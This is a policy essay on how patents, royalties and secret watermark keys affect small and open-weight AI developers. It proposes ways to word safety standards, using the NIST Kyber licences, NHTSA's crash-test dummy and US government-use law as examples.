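Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run the models. This makes it hard to apply a proprietary watermark or collect royalties.

A user who runs a model on their own computer can usually delete the step that watermarks text. According to *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the law firm PLMJ's summary of the EU marking code, the code recommends building the watermark into the model itself. Such a watermark is harder to remove, although a user may be able to weaken it by training the model further.

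A royalty on each copy could bankrupt a developer that gives its model away. At ten cents a copy, a million downloads would cost it $100,000, even if it had earned nothing from them. The developer also couldn't count the copies that users passed on to each other. Open-source licences let people modify and share software without asking, which conflicts with a patent licence that covers only the original developer. OpenUK's *Response to UK Government SEP Consultation* (2025) complains of "systemic issues" with transparency and dispute resolution where standard-essential patents (SEPs) meet open source. OpenUK represents the open-source industry, so it has an interest in cheaper licences.

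The need to keep keys secret may be a bigger obstacle than price. A company whose watermark depends on a secret key would probably refuse to license it for an open-weight model, because every user would receive the software that adds the mark and could study it or forge the mark. Signed metadata has a similar problem, since publishing the signing key would let anyone sign files in the developer's name. Each company that builds a product on the model would therefore need its own certificate and have to pass C2PA's programme. At the ledger's estimate, ten start-ups using the same free model could spend $200,000 between them on conformance.

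Open-weight developers have some protection from patent suits, because a patent owner cannot easily find thousands of scattered users and would recover little money from a developer with no revenue. But a business that wants legal certainty might avoid a model with an unresolved patent claim, even if nobody sues. Releasing a system as open source also does not remove the EU marking duty, because the AI Act's open-source exemption excludes systems subject to that duty.

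### When a small developer pays nothing extra

Small developers can often avoid most of these costs by building on someone else's model and using its built-in watermark, which the supplier may include in the normal price. Even a separate licence at $100,000 a year could be much cheaper than building a comparable watermark, at least for the first few years. If the work took two engineers a year, they would cost $360,000 before any computing, or 18% of the small developer's revenue.

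Of the 33 small firms that answered in the Commission's survey, 25 said that in most cases they would rather buy components with all the patent rights already licensed. Thirteen of 27 said royalties would not significantly affect their business if competitors paid the same.

A small firm may have less protection than it assumes. Of the 26 firms that explained why they had no licence for standard-essential patents, 15 said they assumed they didn't need one because their suppliers had cleared the rights. Yet only ten of 27 said that sellers often guaranteed this.

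Suppliers can also lose the ability to provide this protection. Makers of car components used to buy chips already licensed for 2G and 3G. When 4G arrived, patent owners chose to license carmakers instead, and some European component suppliers left the market. An AI developer whose supplier stopped including a required watermark could face the same sudden change, especially if the supplier also sold a competing product.

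### What the AI Act does for small firms

The AI Act gives small firms several kinds of help, but none of its provisions for them caps royalties or requires owners to license their technology. Small firms get priority access, generally free of charge, to regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems under official supervision. Outside assessors must reduce their fees in line with a firm's size, and small firms can use simpler technical documentation. The marking code also adjusts its paperwork to a signatory's resources and in some cases lets small providers charge heavy users of a detector.

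Two provisions come closer to addressing licensing. Member states must help small firms take part in writing standards, which could let them object before a standard names a patented technique. The Commission's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts between developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

Because the Act sets lower fines for small firms, a developer with $2m in revenue would face a maximum fine of $60,000 for failing to mark its output, less than a $100,000 royalty. But the developer couldn't pay the fine instead of buying a licence, because authorities can also order it to take the product off the market.

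## How can a safety standard be written to keep techniques open?

What a small developer has to pay for depends largely on how the requirement is worded. Suppose a regulator drafts this clause:

> Outputs shall carry watermark X.

One company has patented X and runs its only detector. The clause immediately creates a chokepoint because developers must use X, the law allows no substitute, the owner can refuse to supply it, and nothing limits the price. Seven changes would weaken the owner's position, though each has a drawback.

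### Require a result

> Each image shall carry a mark whose detector finds it in at least 80% of copies altered as described in Annex A and wrongly flags no more than one unmarked image in 1,000.

Developers can now use any mark that passes the test, instead of having to use X. The White House budget office (OMB, 2016) tells US agencies to prefer performance requirements like this one where feasible. The regulator has to design the test, pay for it and keep it up to date. It also has to accept that a passing mark may miss up to 20% of altered images.

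A badly chosen pass mark can recreate the monopoly. In Google's own test, for example, a pass mark of 95% would have excluded every method except SynthID. A company might also suggest testing with alterations to the content that its own method happens to survive. The regulator can catch both problems by trying the draft test on several companies' products. If only one passes, the regulator should either lower the pass mark or admit that it is choosing that product and negotiate with the owner first. It also needs to check who owns the methods that pass, because patents can turn a performance requirement into a monopoly, as SawStop's threatened to do.

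Developers may tune their marks to survive only the alterations in a published test. To prevent this, the regulator can publish the types of alteration and their limits but choose new combinations for each test.

### Accept equivalents quickly

Some good methods may not fit the clause. For example, a developer could keep a fingerprint of every image it generates in a searchable database, without marking the images themselves.

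> A provider may instead use any method that identifies its images at least as reliably. The authority shall decide within two months whether the method qualifies, and the provider may sell its product in the meantime.

This makes a substitute legal, and the deadline makes it workable. In the earlier worked example, a six-month approval process let the owner charge $3.3m a year. With a two-month process, the developer would lose about $1.7m in profit while it waited, spend $1.5m on switching, and lose a little under $0.2m from using the weaker technique. Splitting the total evenly gives a royalty of about $1.7m. If the developer could keep selling during the review, the royalty would fall to $0.85m, or to $0.1m for a newcomer with nothing to replace.

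However, an ineffective method might be on the market for two months. The authority could reduce this risk by asking for test results with the application.

### Find the patents and settle the terms

> Everyone who helps to draft this standard shall search for and disclose any patents or pending applications that may cover a listed method.

Disclosure doesn't remove any of the four conditions by itself, but it warns the drafters while they can still choose another method. The search takes time and money, and companies that didn't help draft the standard have no duty to disclose anything. The drafters therefore also need a licence from every owner they find:

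> The owner of a listed method grants everyone who follows this standard, and their users, an irrevocable licence that binds later owners of the patent. The royalty is 0.5% of revenue from marked products, up to $100,000 a year.

This limits the terms the owner can set and stops it from using its patent to withhold the method. A developer with $2m in revenue from marked products would pay $10,000, and one with $2bn would pay $100,000. A developer that gives its model away would pay nothing, and the licence would cover the people who download the model.

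NIST obtained free licences when it chose Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Two groups of patents threatened the choice. In October 2021 the cryptographer Dan Bernstein proposed in *Patent update* that Kyber and similar methods be put off until the patents expired in 2033, unless their owners abandoned them. NIST instead negotiated a licence with the French research agency CNRS and the University of Limoges, signed in July 2022, and reached a similar agreement over the other patents.

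According to NIST's *PQC License Summary & Excerpts*, anyone implementing Kyber can use the patents for free, including in commercial products, and the licences bind later owners of the patents. The summary mentions a payment by NIST but not the amount. The US licence excludes modified versions of the algorithm. A similar exclusion would be dangerous in a watermark licence, because a developer that strengthened its watermark after an attack could lose its licence. A watermark licence should therefore cover changes developers make to keep meeting the requirement.

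Even a careful agreement covers only the patent owners that sign it. In May 2022 another researcher, Yunlei Zhao, said his patents covered Kyber too, though he wanted credit rather than money. *Patent timeline*, on Bernstein's website, found no public document showing whether NIST had evaluated the claim.

Some patent owners promise not to sue instead of offering a licence. ISARA owned patents in the same field, and its *NIST Grant* excludes firms that sue ISARA or don't make the same promise about their own patents. A developer without patents loses nothing under these terms, but a specialist firm might have to give up its main source of income.

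The regulator should negotiate before it lists the method. If 50 developers like the one in the worked example needed the method, competitive royalties would total $5m a year. Once the law barred sales without it, the same developers might pay $250m a year. If a government then tried to buy a free licence for everyone, the method's owner would compare the offer with that income.

### Secure access to keys and detectors

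> The owner shall also give developers the software, keys and detector access they need to comply, at no extra charge. The owner may run a service instead of releasing a secret key.

A patent licence is of little use to a developer that can't read its own marks. This wording stops the owner from withholding X through secrecy, but to be enforceable it must specify details such as how quickly the service must respond and how many files a developer can check. It should also forbid the owner from using a competitor's unreleased images for anything except detection.

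Running the service costs money, and each extra user is another possible source of attacks. The owner can give each developer a separate key so that one leak doesn't expose everybody's marks. The owner of a secret safety test could likewise run it for developers instead of handing over the questions.

### Wait for a second version

> X may become compulsory only after two organisations with no common owner have built working versions from the published specification.

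A second version shows that the specification is complete and that somebody besides the owner can supply the method. The IETF, which writes internet standards, similarly requires at least two independent versions that work together for its highest level of standard. If the versions need a patent, they must also demonstrate separate successful uses of the licensing process. This condition would expose an owner that promises licences but never grants them.

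Somebody has to pay for the second version, which would cost perhaps $360,000 before computing, and the public would have to wait for the safeguard. If both versions depend on the same patent, developers still need the licence terms.

### Plan for the end

> This listing expires after three years unless the authority renews it. An owner that stops supporting X shall give two years' notice and deposit the keys and detector with the authority. Existing licences continue.

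A review gives better methods a chance to replace X, and the deposit ensures that developers still have a detector after a bankruptcy or a change of strategy. ISO and IEC standards typically go five years between revisions, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). That seems much too long for a watermark that an attacker might break in a month, so the authority should also be able to suspend the listing early.

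Frequent reviews can also be expensive, because a developer that had to replace X after three years could face the $1.5m switching cost again. The authority can reduce this expense by letting old products keep using X for a while, unless X no longer works.

### When everyone needs the same method

A regulator sometimes has good reasons to choose one design. A browser can't easily look for dozens of unrelated watermarks, and two laboratories need the same test to compare models. But standardising how systems connect is often enough, and the rest can be left open. For example, the interoperability options in the EU's marking code let companies keep their own watermarks.

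Car-safety testing shows how a regulator can choose a patented design without making everyone pay for it. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2024) describes the US road-safety regulator's negotiations over a new crash-test dummy. The manufacturer Humanetics had patented part of the dummy's shoulder. NHTSA generally avoids patented parts unless it can get free use or a reasonable licence. Besides cost, it worries that a patent owner might change a part so that it no longer fits or the dummy responds differently in a crash.

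NHTSA built and tested an unpatented alternative to Humanetics' dummy shoulder, and in 2023 it proposed allowing either design. Humanetics then agreed to abandon the relevant patents or promise not to enforce them if the final rule specified only its design. In July 2024 NHTSA tentatively chose Humanetics' design, partly because using a single design would make the dummies' responses more uniform.

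The alternative must have helped persuade Humanetics to agree, though NHTSA doesn't say that it forced the company to. Humanetics could also expect to keep selling dummies, so it had something to gain from giving up the patents. An AI company with other products to sell might accept a similar deal, but a firm that sells only watermark licences probably wouldn't.

### Public money and public custody

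A government can avoid some of these negotiations by paying for the technique, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its free Inspect software. But public funding doesn't always produce an open technique. Under the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can generally keep patents on inventions they make with federal money. The funding agency can use "march-in rights" to require licences in some cases, including when federal regulations require public use of the invention. NIST's *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023) revised the procedure for using these rights. No agency used them in the Act's first forty years, so requiring an open licence in the original grant would be safer.

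Governments can also set terms when they buy AI products. OMB tells agencies to consider a standards body's patent policy when they regulate and when they buy. A standard that includes patented technology counts as a voluntary consensus standard only if the patent policy takes account of both patent owners and users of the technology. A government buyer can go further and require a watermark vendor to offer its other customers the same terms, but this works only if the vendor wants the contract enough to agree.

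Secret safety tests need a different solution, because publishing them would spoil them. An AI safety institute could pay several groups to write questions, which the institute would then own. It would publish the method, the scoring rules, a practice set and any retired questions, but keep the live questions secret. Britain's driving theory test works similarly. A government agency owns the questions, and a contractor runs the test centres. The agency stopped publishing the live questions in 2012 because candidates were memorising them.

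*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* argues that these institutes have the technical staff and public standing to help write standards, and don't depend on selling copies. The same qualities make them well suited to looking after a test. But an institute would be a single gatekeeper, and a slow one could do as much harm as a private owner. It would need a deadline, enough money to meet it, and outside experts who could examine a disputed question in confidence. It would also have to send secret prompts to developers' computers, so public ownership wouldn't prevent leaks.

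### Licences without the owner's consent

If an owner refuses every reasonable offer, a government may be able to license its patent without its consent. Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets the conditions. The prospective user must normally try to negotiate with the owner first, although a government can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive and mainly serve the domestic market, which could be a problem for an AI service with customers around the world. The owner must receive adequate payment based on the licence's economic value, so the price is as uncertain as it is under section 308 of the Clean Air Act.

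*Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created an EU compulsory licence, but only for crises. According to the final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission can grant one as a last resort after the EU has activated one of the listed crisis procedures. A deadline for watermarking images wouldn't qualify as a crisis. Every member state also has its own compulsory licensing law, but the grounds and procedures differ.

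The EU licence doesn't require owners to reveal trade secrets. ECTA (2026), an association of intellectual property practitioners, points out that a patent can be difficult or impossible to use without the relevant know-how. It asks whether a licensee could use the regulation's ban on undermining the licensing process to obtain that know-how. Until a court decides, an access duty in the standard offers much better protection.

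#### US government use

US law has a quicker method for patents. Under section 1498 of Title 28, a company that uses a patented invention for the federal government, with the government's consent, can't be sued for infringement. The patent owner must instead sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" and can't get an injunction. Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918, after the Supreme Court let a patent owner sue a builder of naval destroyers.

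The protection can cover a company that has no government contract. In *IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014), the owner of a passport patent sued an airline for examining electronic passports, which federal law required the airline to do. The appeals court held that the airline was acting for the government. *The Government Made Me Do It*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that other regulated companies might try the same argument.

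An AI developer required by federal law to use a patented watermark could also try a Section 1498 defense, but checking passports is much closer to a government job than selling an image generator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) mentions an offshore driller that needed federal approval for its installation methods but got no protection, because the government hadn't asked it to drill. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by stating in the AI law that the government consents to the patent's use and will pay for it. Section 1498 wouldn't help with a state law such as California's.

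Even a contract that explicitly authorises patent use may not fully protect a supplier from patent claims. The US Army bought about 500 million doses of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine under a contract that authorised any necessary patent use, but in February 2026 a trial judge ruled that section 1498 covered only the six million or so doses given to federal employees, because the rest went to the public. Moderna agreed to pay the patent owners $950m, and may owe up to $1.3bn more if the appeals court upholds the ruling, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026).

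Mossoff's *Amicus Brief in Arbutus v. Moderna* supports the judge's view that the law doesn't cover doses for private citizens. The Justice Department argues that the ruling would discourage contractors and raise the government's costs. The judge's view would also be bad for AI developers, because their watermarked images go mostly to the public too.

### The case against strong limits

Strict licensing terms could leave regulators with fewer good techniques to choose from. Suppose a specialist firm spends $20m on a watermark that stays useful for five years. If 50 developers each paid $100,000 a year, the firm would earn $25m over that period and cover its costs. With 30 developers it would earn $15m and lose money, and under a royalty-free rule it would earn nothing. The capped royalty in the rewritten clause would bring in less than $100,000 a year from most small developers.

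This objection is weaker for companies that need the technique themselves. Google developed SynthID for its own products and released the text version for free. Evidence also suggests that compulsory licensing can increase invention. During the First World War, the United States began licensing German-owned chemical patents to American firms. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that invention by Americans later rose by about 20% in the affected fields. But the German owners had made those inventions without expecting to lose control of them, so we can't infer from the study whether firms would invest as much if they expected a compulsory licence.

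A 1956 antitrust settlement required the Bell telephone company to license its existing patents royalty-free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but had no effect within it, where Bell continued to exclude competitors. This result supports requiring access to detectors and keys as well as patents.

Owners may also refuse to take part, as several did after IEEE tightened its patent rules in 2015. A refusal could leave a serious gap unless the drafters have another good method. Owners do sometimes give everyone free use of a patent, as in the NIST and NHTSA agreements, but NIST could offer money and NHTSA had an alternative design.

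Negotiations can also delay a safety measure. In April 2022 NIST blamed "legal and procedural steps" for holding up its encryption decision, according to the timeline on Bernstein's website. An internal draft had named Kyber in early March, and NIST announced it in early July, so the patent talks may have delayed the announcement by up to four months. That seems reasonable to avoid an eleven-year wait or a patent dispute affecting every user, but it would be harder to defend if a newly released model were helping people make weapons.

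In an emergency, a regulator can require a result immediately and let developers use any technique that achieves it. If only one method works and it is patented, the law can allow its use at once and have a court set the payment later. These objections justify paying inventors and acting quickly when necessary, but they don't justify letting a technique's owner set any terms it likes.

### Matching the remedy to the technique

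For watermarks, the most useful measures are to require a result that several companies can meet, set a common way to query detectors, and guarantee access to those detectors. A patent licence becomes essential if only one method passes. The regulator should also test whether a small developer can obtain and use the watermark in practice, since the owner may give a large company help that it doesn't offer to everyone.

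For evaluations, public custody and a published method matter more than a copyright licence. Letting several evaluators run the same test would be better than requiring a second independent test, since two tests might give the same model different grades. The standard would also need rules to stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

For alignment methods, a regulator should specify how the model must behave rather than how to train it. Developers can then use published methods or design around a patent, with compulsory licensing as a last resort. If published methods can't reach the required level of safety, a government could fund research into methods that can and publish enough detail for others to repeat them. Lowering the requirement would be cheaper, but the public would bear the extra risk.
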